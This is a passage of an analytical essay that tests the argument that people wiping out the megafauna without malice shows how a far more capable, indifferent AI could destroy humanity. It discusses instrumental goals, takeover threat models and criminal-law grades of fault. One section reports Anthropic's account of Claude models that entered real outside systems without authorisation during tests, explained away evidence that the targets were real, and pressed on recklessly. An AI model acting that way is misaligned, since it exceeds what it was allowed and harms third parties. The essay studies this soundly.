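# Extinctions caused without malice as evidence about capable, indifferent agents

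## The argument in outline and the events it rests on

Most of the world's largest land animals died out over roughly the last 50,000 years, including the mammoths, the giant ground sloths of the Americas and, much later, the moa, the huge flightless birds of New Zealand. Many researchers think people caused a good part of this by hunting for food and using the land in other everyday ways, with no wish to end any species. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) take these losses as a precedent. They argue that if people could wipe out the mammoths while only trying to feed themselves, an AI system far more capable than people might wipe out humanity while pursuing some other goal, without hating anyone.

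### What died out, and when

Megafauna are large animals, usually those weighing about 45 kg or more, so the term covers animals the size of a big sheep as well as elephants. The extinctions discussed here are known as the late Quaternary extinctions, after the geological period that began about 2.6 million years ago and continues today. Our World in Data's *Did humans cause the Quaternary megafauna extinction?* (2022) puts the number at more than 178 species of mammals heavier than 44 kg between 52,000 and 9,000 BCE. Because that count covers only mammals, it excludes the moa and the elephant birds of Madagascar.

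Some continents lost far more large mammals than others. The table below gives the number of large-mammal genera (groups of closely related species, such as the mammoths) that each continent lost, with dates that Our World in Data collected from several reviews.

| Region | People arrived (years ago) | Main losses (years ago) | Large-mammal genera lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 44,000–65,000 | 50,000–32,000, possibly most of them before 40,000 | 14 of 16 (88%) |
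| Eurasia (loss dates for the north) | 40,000–48,000 | 48,000–23,000, then 14,000–10,000 | 9 of 26 (35%) |
| North America | 12,000–20,000 | 15,600–11,500, most of them after 13,500 | 34 of 47 (72%) |
| South America | 8,000–16,000 | 12,000–8,000 | 50 of 60 (83%) |
| Africa | people evolved there | at least three genera in the last 11,700 | 10 of 48 (21%) |

Extinctions on islands came later still. Ground sloths survived in the West Indies until about 4,500 years ago, some 6,000 years after they disappeared from the American mainland, and the elephant birds of Madagascar outlived the American mammoth and mastodon by about 8,000 years. People reached Madagascar somewhere between 4,000 and 10,000 years ago, and New Zealand last, between roughly 700 and 2,200 years ago.

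These dates are less certain than they look in a table. If the large animals of Australia lasted until 40,000 years ago, they coexisted with people for 25,000 years if people arrived 65,000 years ago, but may have died out almost immediately if people arrived 45,000 years ago. The South American range runs as late as 8,000 years ago, though another estimate in the same compilation puts the arrival near 14,600 years ago. The genus counts include genera that disappeared from a continent but survived elsewhere, as six of North America's 34 did.

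The broad order of the extinctions is clear enough. They came first in Australia, tens of thousands of years later in the Americas, and last on remote islands. Africa, where large mammals had always lived alongside people and their ancestors, had the lightest losses. Few people were involved. Our World in Data puts the world population at only about 5 million by 8,000 BCE, when the continental losses were nearly over. The climate was also changing during several of these periods, and researchers still dispute how much of the loss people caused.

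### What AI researchers mean by a capable agent

In *If We Succeed* (2022), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, defines an agent as an entity that perceives and acts. This includes thermostats, people, companies and robots. Russell measures an agent's intelligence by how well its actions are likely to serve its objectives, and its power by how far it can achieve them whatever others want or do. In this report, a *capable agent* is a person, group or machine that can reach its goals in many settings, including against resistance. None of these definitions requires the agent to be conscious or to have feelings about anybody.

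The literature on catastrophic risk uses a narrower definition of an agent, which excludes thermostats. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, requires three properties. The system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, engineering, hacking or political strategy. It makes and carries out plans toward objectives, using a model of the world. That model is good enough to represent the consequences of gaining or losing power over people. A chess program makes plans but doesn't meet this standard, because it doesn't model the world beyond the board.

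An AI system is *misaligned* when its goals differ from those its makers intended. Carlsmith applies the word only to unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with the system's objectives, so a program that merely crashes is not misaligned. Russell thinks the most likely source of trouble is people leaving something they care about out of the objectives they write. His example in *Human Compatible* (2019) is a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible. It gives tumours to every living person because that is the quickest way to run the drug trials, although its goal is benevolent and it acts without malice.

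### How the comparison entered writing on AI

The idea that machines might one day be to people what people are to animals is older than the computer. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which *Human Compatible* quotes at length, opponents of machines warn that people will sink to the rank of "the beasts of the field" beside their own creations. Butler's characters feared being enslaved by machines, while writers on AI in this century have been more concerned with a machine that has no interest in people.

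The best-known statement of the worry that an indifferent AI could harm people does not mention animals. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), published two years later as a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press). Yudkowsky wrote that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", and that people are made of atoms it may have another use for. He later restated the point in a list of claims addressed to the economist Bryan Caplan. In the version Caplan (2016) reproduces, an AI built to make paperclips need not hate a person to do harm, because leaving that person alive means forgoing the paperclips it could have made from the same matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the paperclip example in 2003. A later LessWrong essay, *But why would the AI kill us?*, quotes the line about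 atoms in answer to the question of why an indifferent AI would not simply leave people alone.

In October 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking took questions from the public on Reddit, and a teacher asked how to answer students who thought he believed in evil machines. Hawking replied, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." Tegmark (2015) reprinted the reply in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, and CNN's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* (2015) also carried it. Hawking asked the reader to imagine running a hydroelectric project that will flood a valley with an anthill in it, drowning the ants even though the engineer has no grudge against them.

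In Hawking's example, the ants die because they are in the way, whereas in Yudkowsky's, the AI kills people to use the matter in their bodies. The extinct megafauna may have died for both reasons. The proposed human causes include hunting, in which people wanted the animals themselves, as well as burning the landscape and introducing new species, which could have killed them as a side effect.

A biologist in the same session objected that living species compete for resources because billions of years of selection have shaped them to reproduce, and that a machine need not have any such drive. This is probably the most important objection to the whole comparison. Hawking granted that a designed AI could in principle have any goals. He then cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro for the view that a very intelligent system would probably still try to survive and acquire resources, because both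 help with almost any other goal. Energy, materials and safety from interference are therefore *instrumental goals*, things an agent seeks because they help it get something else. Much of the case for expecting an AI to compete for resources as living species do depends on Hawking's reply.

Bostrom introduced the gorilla example. The summary of his book in Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014) states that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and that the fate of people could come to depend on machines in the same way. In *Human Compatible*, Russell called this the *gorilla problem*, which he defined as whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains much more intelligent machines. Gorillas are still alive, so the example shows dependence, not extinction. Later in the book, Russell remarks that great apes and whales survive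 only because people allow it, and that this is even less comfort to the species people have already wiped out.

Other writers named such species. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Amnon Eden (2016) says that the risks of AI come from indifference and that serious writers on the subject reject the robot uprising shown in films. His examples are pigs, which farmers keep in cramped cages because people like bacon, and the sea mink, which hunters exterminated without setting out to. He adds that the wider the gap in intelligence, the more indifferent the superior party may be. This is a further claim, and two examples are thin support for it. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Max Tegmark (2023) uses the West African black rhinoceros. He writes that people drove it extinct "not because we were rhino-haters", but because they were smarter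 and had other plans for its habitat and its horn. He also mentions the extinct megafauna, warning of minds that "care less about us than we cared about mammoths".

All these works give the animals only a sentence or two, to illustrate a point the writer has reached by other means, usually by reasoning about goals and resources. None of the writers examines how the mammoth or the sea mink died out. One post on the Effective Altruism Forum, by a user called kpurens, tries to argue from the fossils. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* begins with Georges Cuvier, the anatomist whose work on mammoth remains settled an old debate over whether species could die out. It then describes how extinctions coincided with human arrivals, and takes this as a sign that intelligent agents can eliminate less intelligent competitors. The losses seem to have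 been quick, and to have fallen mainly on large mammals that competed with people directly or indirectly.

The post is short and treats it as settled that humans caused the extinctions, which many specialists would dispute. It acknowledges that humans are the only clearly intelligent agents on record, so its sample is a single species. It also includes hopeful cases, noting that Africa's animals evolved alongside people and mostly survived, and that dogs have benefited greatly from living with people. A commenter added the darker point that *Homo sapiens* is the last survivor of about a dozen upright, highly social, human-like species.

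### The four premises

Put together from these sources, the argument runs as follows.

1. People caused the late Quaternary extinctions, or most of them.
2. They did so through ordinary use of resources, above all hunting for food, and not out of hostility to the animals.
3. What made this possible was that people were far more capable than the animals and that nothing effectively restrained them.
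4. Future AI systems may combine the same features: great superiority in capability, goals that give the weaker party's survival no weight, and no effective restraint.

Therefore such systems could destroy people without hostility.

The first three premises concern the past and the fourth is a forecast. Scientists have long disputed Premise 1, at least for the continents, where a changing climate is the rival explanation. Premise 2 is less disputed, but the evidence for it is indirect. Bones and stone tools can show that people killed an animal, but they are much poorer evidence of what the hunters felt about it. Some cases also fit the premise less well. People hunted cave lions, for example, and had more reason to see a lion near the camp as an enemy than a ground sloth.

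Carlsmith finds the general comparison suggestive but raises an objection to premise 3. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled what happens to mice. A lone human without education or tools would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Accumulated culture and technology may therefore explain more of people's advantage than intelligence does. This objection applies mainly to versions of the argument based on the smarter species, such as Tegmark's. The word "capable" in the premise is broad enough to cover spears, fire and cooperation, but that breadth makes it less clear which machines would have the same advantage.

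Readers who accept the history tend to object to premise 4. People choose how to build and train AI systems and can decide what to let them do, whereas mammoths had no influence over what humans became. The summary of Bostrom's book calls this the advantage of the first move. Carlsmith considers it the more important weakness in the analogy, but notes that whether such control will be good enough is a further question. A critic may also doubt that an AI would want what people need, or that its concern for people would be exactly zero.

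The conclusion is only that AI could treat people this way, with no probability attached. Premises 1 to 3 therefore do not have to hold for every continent. One well-documented species that people drove extinct while making a living would be enough to show that such a thing happens. Anyone who argues that AI is *likely* to treat people this way has to show much more, both about how regularly capable newcomers have destroyed weaker species and about how closely an AI would resemble them.

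## Malice, indifference and recklessness told apart

According to Premise 2, people destroyed the megafauna without hostility. This is compatible with many attitudes, since a hunter could have revered the mammoth or never thought about it beyond the next meal. Writers who compare AI with early humans usually have the second kind of hunter in mind.

*Malice* means wanting another's harm for its own sake or out of hostility. *Indifference* means giving another's welfare or survival no weight when choosing what to do. *Limited concern* means giving it some weight, but so little that most other aims override it. A malicious agent will give up something else it wants in order to harm its victim, while an indifferent agent will give up nothing either to cause harm or to avoid it. An agent with limited concern will give up only a little to avoid doing harm.

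Recklessness and negligence concern something else, namely how an agent handles the risk of doing harm. Criminal lawyers have defined both with some care.

### Grades of fault in criminal law

According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, older criminal statutes often punished people for acting "maliciously" or "wickedly", words with no fixed meaning. In 1962 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, proposed four defined terms instead in its *Model Penal Code*, which many US states have since drawn on.

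Suppose a landowner drains a pond and a colony of frogs dies. She kills them *purposely* if their death is her "conscious object". She kills them *knowingly* if she wants only to grow wheat on the land but is practically certain that the frogs will die. She acts *recklessly* if she is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk to them and goes ahead anyway, and *negligently* if she should be aware of such a risk but isn't. Recklessness and negligence also require that her conduct fall grossly short of what a law-abiding or reasonable person would do in her place.

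None of these definitions depends on hatred. A hired killer acts purposely but may feel nothing about the victim, and a father who drives too fast with his children in the car is reckless with people he loves. The grade of fault therefore doesn't show whether an agent feels malice, indifference or affection toward those it harms.

The code also applies the grades separately to each part of an offence. A hunter who fires at a deer beside a footpath in fog may, with the same shot, kill the deer purposely and a walker recklessly. This matters for the megafauna because killing an animal and ending its species are different results.

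### Intended and merely foreseen harm

The distinction between acting purposely and acting knowingly resembles one that philosophers have argued over since Thomas Aquinas. He defended killing in self-defence because the defender intends to save a life and the attacker's death is "beside the intention". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates the modern version with a terror bomber, who kills civilians to break the enemy's will, and a tactical bomber, who attacks a military target, certain that just as many civilians will die nearby. According to the doctrine, the tactical bombing may be permissible even though the terror bombing is not.

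Under the doctrine of double effect, the good must be large enough to justify the harm, and plausible versions also require the agent to look for less harmful alternatives. The philosopher Michael Walzer adds that the agent must accept some extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce the harm. An indifferent agent fails that condition by definition, since it would give up nothing. Intended harm doesn't always involve ill will either. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a life intends the injury but may regret it.

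It is hard to say exactly what an agent intends. McMahan's *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) discusses Jonathan Bennett's point that the terror bomber only needs the civilians to *appear* dead until the enemy surrenders. If agents intend no more than their plans require, hardly anyone intends to kill. A mammoth hunter would intend only to get meat, and the mammoth's death would be a side effect.

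Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, avoided this result by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in a plan that depends on that involvement, and whether the involvement leads to harm. The terror bomber and the mammoth hunter do this, but the tactical bomber does not. Quinn thought such harm harder to justify because it treats the victim as available for the agent's purposes. McMahan found the proposal promising but too broad. If someone asks an uncle to close the car windows in a storm, there may be a one-in-a-million chance that lightning kills him. If it does, his part in the plan has led to his death, but nobody has wronged him. Quinn's test still works well as a rough way of sorting harms.

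Joshua Knobe's research, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also found that people more readily call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. If someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower, many would say he intended the death. If he did it to save five people, they tend to say he merely foresaw it. Anyone who judges prehistoric hunters, or a machine, by how badly things turned out could easily attribute intent where there was none.

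### Four routes to harm without malice

An agent without malice can destroy a weaker party by consuming it, by competing for what it needs, by damaging it as a by-product of other activity, or by removing it as an obstacle. One way to tell these apart is to ask how the agent would have fared if the victims had never existed.

| Route | Example | How the agent would fare without the victims |
|---|---|---|
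| Consumption | People hunt mammoths for meat | Worse, because it would lose the meat |
| Competition | People take the prey that large cats live on | Better, because it would have more prey to itself |
| By-product damage | Fishing nets drown animals that nobody meant to catch | About the same |
| Removal | Herders kill the wolves that take their sheep | Better, because it would keep the sheep without having to kill wolves |

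By Quinn's test, consumption and removal deliberately involve the victim in the agent's plan, whereas competition and by-product damage do not.

The same hunting can harm different species in different ways. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) argue in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* that people were the main cause of the losses. Besides the large herbivores, they list sabre-toothed cats, scavenging birds and large dung beetles among the extinct. If they are right, people ate the herbivores and competed with the cats for them. The beetles could have died out because the herbivores' dung disappeared, without anyone directly harming or even noticing them.

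A species' chance of survival also depends on how the agent harms it. An agent that consumes its victims has a reason to leave some alive, at least if it plans ahead. Competition and by-product damage may stop short of extinction because the agent has taken all it wants or finished its project. Removing obstacles is more dangerous in this respect, because the agent succeeds only when nothing remains in its way. If every member of a species is an obstacle, the agent has to kill or displace all of them.

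### Whether removal still counts as indifference

A herder who shoots a wolf to protect his sheep acts purposely, in the *Model Penal Code*'s sense, because he is trying to kill it. He may still be indifferent to the wolf, in that he doesn't care whether it suffers. His behavior once the wolf stops being a problem shows whether he is indifferent or malicious. If the pack moves to a valley without sheep, a malicious herder will follow it instead of going home as an indifferent one would.

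The philosopher Jonathan Quong draws a related distinction between *eliminative* killing, which gets rid of a threat, and *opportunistic* killing, which uses the victim as a tool for survival. *On Killing Threats as a Means* (2015) argues that this distinction is not enough to explain why someone may kill an innocent person who poses a threat, but it still describes motives well. In both cases the killer wants the death only as a means and need not be hostile to the victim.

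So removal can count as indifference, but the word describes only the agent's motive, and the agent may still behave much like an enemy. A quarry owner whose blasting endangers a hiker isn't trying to hit anyone, and the hiker can walk away. By contrast, an agent that wants an obstacle gone has a reason to anticipate resistance and to block an escape that would let the obstacle come back. A plan to harm only those who get in the agent's way is also little comfort, since a conditional purpose generally still counts as a purpose under the code. In the argument that an AI would remove people as potential rivals, the AI is indifferent in this sense.

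### Hunters, builders and bounties

A hunter who kills for food may also want the herd to last. She kills each animal on purpose, and she cares whether the herd survives because it supplies her meat, though she may not care about the welfare of any animal in it. This self-interested concern is likely to fade if she finds better food or expects a rival band to kill whatever she spares. It restrains her only if she can tell that the herd is shrinking.

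Hawking's anthill is a purer case of indifference. In Eden's version, it lies in the path of a new motorway, and the builder's fault depends on details the example leaves out. If he never sees the ants, he isn't negligent by ordinary standards, since few people expect builders to look for them. If he sees the mound and drives over it, he kills the ants knowingly, as a by-product. If he poisons them because they are undermining the road, he kills them purposely, and the route is removal. He may be equally indifferent to the ants in all three cases.

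Bounties are harder to classify. From 1888 to 1909 the Tasmanian government paid a pound for each adult thylacine, a striped marsupial predator about the size of a large dog, because sheep farmers blamed thylacines for their losses. It paid for more than 2,000 animals. The last known thylacine died in a Hobart zoo in 1936. In North America, the Massachusetts colony began paying for dead wolves in 1630, and in 1915 the US government began employing its own hunters. By the mid-twentieth century, wolves had disappeared from almost all of the United States outside Alaska and northern Minnesota.

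These campaigns set out to clear a predator from farming country, so they are poor examples of extinction by accident. It is less clear that malice drove them. The governments wanted to protect livestock, which makes this removal, but many farmers also hated wolves, and it would be hard to separate that hatred from their grievance about sheep. The hunters had their own motives, since anyone who lives on bounties has a reason to leave some breeding females alive so that the payments continue. The wolf survived as a species because it also lived in places the campaigns never reached, but by the time of the bounties the thylacine lived only in Tasmania.

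### What early hunters wanted

People who hunted mammoths were not indifferent to them in the way the builder is to ants. Svenning and colleagues describe the human relationship with large animals as sometimes adversarial, sometimes reverential and always practical, because people depended on what they got from the animals. Prehistoric artists in many parts of the world focused on the largest animals they would have met. Svenning and colleagues take this art as evidence of respect, but it is much weaker evidence of restraint, because people can admire an animal and still kill every one they meet.

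The hunters meant to kill individual animals, but nothing suggests that they aimed to end the species. To have caused the extinction knowingly, they would have needed to be practically certain that their hunting would lead to it, and a band that saw only its own hunting grounds couldn't count the mammoths on a continent. Recklessness, in the legal sense, requires awareness of the risk. Until Cuvier's time, even naturalists disputed that species could die out, so it would be strange to assume that Ice Age hunters had that risk in mind. Some must have noticed that game was getting scarce nearby, but a herd may simply have moved on, so it is hard to call them even negligent.

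Premise 2 therefore stands as worded, because it rules out only hostility. The further claim that people gave the mammoths' survival no weight has little support. In one respect, this strengthens the comparison with AI. If people caused these extinctions, then people can wipe out a species they value and will miss. The next section explains how ordinary hunting can do this. An AI that placed some value on people might likewise destroy them if it misjudged the total effect of its actions.

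However, people killed mammoths largely because they valued them as food. Svenning and colleagues remark that the animals' importance to people seems to have worked against them. An AI with no use for people would lack this motive and would need another reason to harm them. It would also be odd to expect ignorance from a machine that can foresee consequences better than people can. Under premise 4, we should expect AI to disregard the weaker party's survival completely. Early hunters probably lacked such complete disregard, so the case for expecting it of AI has to rest on something other than the extinctions.

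### The Claude incidents of 2026

AI systems have already harmed outsiders without apparent malice, though on a far smaller scale. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered other organisations' real computer systems without authorisation. All four happened during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

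Anthropic identified two main faults. The models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, which the company calls biased reasoning. They were also reckless, meaning willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. In July it had given a milder account, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said.

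The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, and they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the moment just before it committed to a harmful plan. When they added signs that the target was real, the model acknowledged that it might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It went ahead with the plan in about 45% of replays, with or without those signs. It did stop when told outright that the target was live on the public internet.

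When the model went ahead after admitting that the target might be real, it came close to recklessness in the legal sense. The long stretches in which it insisted that everything was simulated are harder to judge. Under the *Model Penal Code*, someone who is aware of a high probability that something is true counts as knowing it, unless he "actually believes" that it isn't. Much therefore depends on whether the model's stated belief was genuine. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity gave weak evidence that the belief was not entirely genuine, and the company's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. If the belief was genuine, negligence is the better description. Anthropic uses that word too, because the model never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

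Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was taking part in the exercise. It was careless about whether it had permission, and when Anthropic reran key moments, its reasoning raised that question in only 1.5% of cases. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which it acted against the target from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit prohibition cut it to zero.

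A wholly indifferent agent would not care whether its targets were real, except where this affected its task. Anthropic noticed something like this in Mythos 5, which sometimes remarked that its next step would work whether or not the target was real. The company writes that this "may be indicative of broader indifference", but adds that the model made such remarks only about practical questions, not while causing harm. Clear evidence that a target was real or off limits usually stopped the models, which looks more like limited concern. It could also be obedience, since a model may follow an instruction to leave outsiders alone and still give their welfare no weight.

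The models also did not reliably stop on their own. An internal research model broke off its attack when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If the instructions let it quit without penalty, the same model always gave up soon after its original target went offline. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the test setup prevented it. Part of the problem was that the models kept working on tasks they could not finish.

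Anthropic, which built the models, reported these findings itself. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with access to Anthropic's records and staff. If Anthropic's account is right, ignorance is a plausible failing in a capable machine. Unlike a mammoth hunter, whom no one could have told how many mammoths were left, Mythos 5 had good evidence that its targets were real and explained it away.

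## How ordinary hunting can end a species

Hunters can wipe out a species while killing only a few animals a year, if they kill them a little faster than the survivors breed. Large animals are the most vulnerable because they breed slowly. An elephant carries a single calf for almost two years, and mammoths, close relatives of elephants, probably bred at a similar pace.

### A herd under steady hunting

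Ecologists often describe a hunted population with this equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − hN

Here N is the number of animals, and dN/dt is how fast that number changes, in animals per year. K is the carrying capacity, the largest population the land can feed. The growth rate r is the yearly surplus of births over natural deaths, as a share of the population, when animals are few and food is plentiful. Hunters kill a share h of the population each year.

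The first part of the equation, rN(1 − N/K), is natural growth. It is low when few animals are left to breed or the land is nearly full, and it peaks when the population is half of K. The second part, hN, is the number of animals hunters kill.

Suppose the land can feed 10,000 animals and r is 0.04, or 4% a year. If hunters start killing 2% of the animals each year, the herd shrinks at first. The survivors then have more food each, so more of their young live, and eventually births make up for the kill. The herd settles at K(1 − h/r), which is 5,000, and people can go on taking 100 animals a year indefinitely. If they kill 5% a year instead, the herd keeps shrinking, because even in the best conditions it grows by only 4% a year, and after about 760 years only one animal is left.

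The herd will die out if hunters take a larger share of it each year than its growth rate, r. They can take 3% a year indefinitely, but 5% will eventually wipe it out. The same 5% would only slightly reduce the population of a species that breeds fast. If r were 0.4, a plausible figure for small game, the population would settle at 8,750.

A growth rate of 4% is on the low side even for very large animals. *Megafauna extinction* (Bulte, Horan and Shogren, 2006) cites maximum rates of 7% for elephants and 16% for rhinos. At 7%, the herd in the example would survive with almost 2,900 animals if people killed 5% a year, and they would have to kill more than 7% a year to wipe it out.

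The table shows the herd under 5% hunting, with r back at 4%. The last column gives the number of animals left after another 40 years, roughly one hunter's working life.

| Years since hunting began | Animals left | Animals killed that year | Animals left 40 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 500 | 2,891 |
| 100 | 1,043 | 52 | 614 |
| 200 | 304 | 15 | 196 |
| 300 | 104 | 5 | 69 |
| 500 | 14 | fewer than 1 | 9 |

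For someone who began hunting in year 200, the herd would shrink by little more than 1% a year, a change that a hard winter could easily hide. By old age he would find two animals where he used to find three, and his grandchildren would think the smaller number was normal.

The decline in the first 40 years, by contrast, would be hard to miss, because the herd halves in 18 years. That steep start comes from assuming that people begin killing 5% of a full herd all at once, when the first arrivals would have been few. The end of the table is also unrealistically smooth. A real population of 14 animals could die out in one bad year, or because the last males and females failed to find each other. Ecologists call it an Allee effect when animals breed or survive less well because so few are left.

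### Why the hunters do not starve first

A predator that lives on a single prey species usually can't finish it off, because the predator's own numbers fall when the prey becomes rare. A second equation, for the hunters, shows why. It is a simplified form of one that Bulte and colleagues use:

dH/dt = gH(1 − S/(aN + m))

H is the number of people and g is their maximum growth rate. The share of the herd that one person kills in a year is a, so the hunting rate h in the first equation is now aH. Each person gets aN animals a year from the herd, plus other food that would feed them as well as m animals. S is the amount a person needs. The human population grows when people get more than S and shrinks when they get less.

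Suppose a is 0.0001, so one person kills one animal a year from a full herd of 10,000, and S is 0.4 animals a year. Without other food, the human population grows while the herd is above 4,000 and shrinks when it is below that. After some swings, the populations settle at 4,000 animals and 240 people.

Now suppose that fish, roots and small game can feed 500 people without the herd. If each person keeps killing large animals at the same rate, together they kill 5% of the herd a year, and it declines as the table shows. Any group of more than 400 people would be enough to wipe it out. By the time 100 animals remain, the 500 people kill only five a year. The herd is then a tiny part of their diet, so they will lose very little when it disappears. Hunters who need their prey are limited in how far they can deplete it, even if they care nothing about it, and having other food removes that limit.

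Alternative food does not always have this effect. Bulte and colleagues built a model of North America in which households plan only for the current year, dividing their time between hunting, growing or gathering plants, and making other goods. When large animals were the only food, the herds fell to about a tenth of what the land could feed and then stabilised. Adding plant food made the herds 9% smaller and the human population 25% larger, but the animals still survived. People who grow food spend less time hunting, and they hunt even less as game becomes scarce.

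When Bulte and colleagues included small game in their model, the large animals died out in every version, even with the main assumptions shifted by a third in the large animals' favour. People hunting deer or hares sometimes meet a mammoth and kill it too. Small game replaces its losses quickly, so it keeps the hunters numerous, and they go on meeting the last large animals by chance. To survive, the large animals would have needed a population growth rate above 31% a year, far higher than that of any elephant or rhino.

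This result depends on hunters finding both kinds of prey on the same trips. If they hunted small animals by day and large ones by night, they would give up the night hunt as large animals became rare, and the herds would recover. Bulte and colleagues note that Webster (1981) expected small game to protect the megafauna because hunters could switch to it, but they think some overlap between the two hunts is more realistic. They compare the mammoths with African rhinos. Poachers would lose money hunting only rhinos, but ivory pays for the trip, and a poacher who meets a rhino while following elephants will shoot it too.

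Their other comparison is with the brown tree snake, which people accidentally brought to Guam. It has destroyed much of the island's birdlife while living largely on small lizards, which breed fast enough to withstand it. This matters for premise 3, which claims that people could destroy the megafauna because they were far more capable. A snake has no tools or language and cannot plan. It needed only a way of hunting that the birds had no defence against and something else to eat when the birds ran out. Capability in a broad sense still matters, since people could live in more places and on more foods than any snake, but the extinctions may not have required much intelligence.

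### Prey without fear and herds without owners

Animals that have never met a human hunter may not run from one. Biologists call such prey *naive*. Unlike the large animals of Africa and much of Eurasia, those of Australia and the Americas, and later the moa of New Zealand, first met people who were already skilled hunters.

In the equations, naivety raises a, the share of the herd that one person can kill in a year. If it doubled a, 200 people could threaten the herd instead of 400. But if the animals grew wary and a fell by a third, the 500 people in the example would kill about 3.3% of the herd a year, and the herd would settle at around 1,700 animals instead of dying out.

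Even hunters who noticed the decline might not have been able to stop it. Economists call a resource *open access* when nobody can keep others from using it. Suppose ten bands hunt the example herd when it has 1,000 animals left, and each band kills five a year. Together they take 50 animals, but the herd adds only 36. If one band stops hunting, the others still take 45, and the herd keeps shrinking. At least three bands would have to stop altogether, and even then the other seven could kill the animals those three had spared. A band that holds back bears the whole loss of meat but can expect only a small share of any benefit. Later experiments have put AI systems in much the same position.

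Sole ownership would not necessarily save the herd. A spared animal adds at most 4% a year to the owner's stock, so an owner worried about surviving this winter may well prefer the meat now. It is also uncertain whether prehistoric herds were open to everyone. Hunting peoples often have customs about who may hunt where, and Bulte and colleagues say they left out any rules people might have made as game became scarce. They do cite archaeologist Steven Mithen's observation that hunter-gatherers do not seem to plan their food supply more than a year ahead. If that is right, such rules would have had to work without anyone calculating the herd's future.

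### Simulations of the real extinctions

The *overkill hypothesis* holds that human hunting was the main cause of the megafauna extinctions. Paul Martin, its best-known advocate, and James Mosimann simulated it for North America in 1975. In their model, people entered the continent around 11,500 years ago and swept across it in a front, killing the large animals as they went. According to *New World Pleistocene Extinctions*, critics answered that people had probably arrived earlier, that the model's human population density, population growth and kill rate were all too high, and that a single front was too simple. Bulte and colleagues add that the fossils do not support an advancing front.

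John Alroy's 2001 simulation answered several of these objections. He modelled 41 species of large plant-eaters separately instead of treating them as one herd, and he assumed that the human population grew slowly and hunted little. Scientific American's *Humans Drove Mammoths and Other Megafauna to Extinction* reports that the model correctly predicted whether each species survived for 32 of the 41. Alroy concluded that extinction had been unavoidable once people arrived.

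Someone who guessed that every species would die might have done nearly as well as Alroy, who correctly predicted the fate of 32 out of 41 species (78%), because North America lost 72% of its large-mammal genera by Our World in Data's count. Alroy's more important result is that modest hunting was enough to cause the extinctions. The losses took about 1,000 years in his account, and he told Gallessich (2001), in *Humans Hunted Mammals to Extinction in North America*, that people did not realise what they were doing until it was too late.

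Archaeologists have found little sign that people in Australia specialised in hunting big game more than 40,000 years ago. In *Selective hunting of juveniles as a cause of the imperceptible overkill*, Brook and Johnson (2006) asked whether people could have ended *Diprotodon*, the largest marsupial known, by killing only its young. A young animal is presumably easier to kill than an adult, so hunters would not have needed special weapons. They found that one or two such kills a year for every ten people would have been enough to cause extinction within centuries. In a species that lives long and breeds slowly, adults can survive for years while too few young grow up to replace them.

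Brook and Johnson describe this process as "all but imperceptible" to anyone living through it. If they are right, people could have caused the extinction without mass kills or elaborate hunting tools. But this also makes the explanation harder to test, because it fits a record with few kill sites as well as one with many.

Fewer hunters are needed to end a species on a small island. Cyprus had a dwarf hippo of about 130 kg and a dwarf elephant of about 500 kg, and both disappeared soon after people arrived around 14,000 years ago. Bradshaw, Saltré and colleagues modelled the two species with archaeological and fossil data in *Small populations of Palaeolithic humans in Cyprus hunted endemic megafauna to extinction* (2024). Cyprus Mail's *Could early humans have caused extinction of Cyprus dwarf hippos* (2024) reports their finding that people could have wiped out both in less than 1,000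 years, although some earlier researchers had thought the human population was too small to do so.

Newer models include geography and a changing climate. *Climate Change, Humans, and the Extinction of the Woolly Mammoth* (Nogués-Bravo, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2008) combined a map of suitable climate with a population model. Other researchers have since interpreted this work to mean that people contributed only late in the extinction, by killing off mammoths that a warming climate had already made rare.

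Fordham, Brown and colleagues reject that view in *Process-explicit models reveal pathway to extinction for woolly mammoth using pattern-oriented validation*. They simulated the mammoths of Eurasia from 21,000 years ago in steps of 25 years, about one mammoth generation. They ran more than 90,000 versions, each with a different combination of climate needs, breeding, movement, human numbers and hunting. They kept the 900 that best matched ancient DNA and dated fossils, which show how fast the population fell, where mammoths lived, and when and where they died out.

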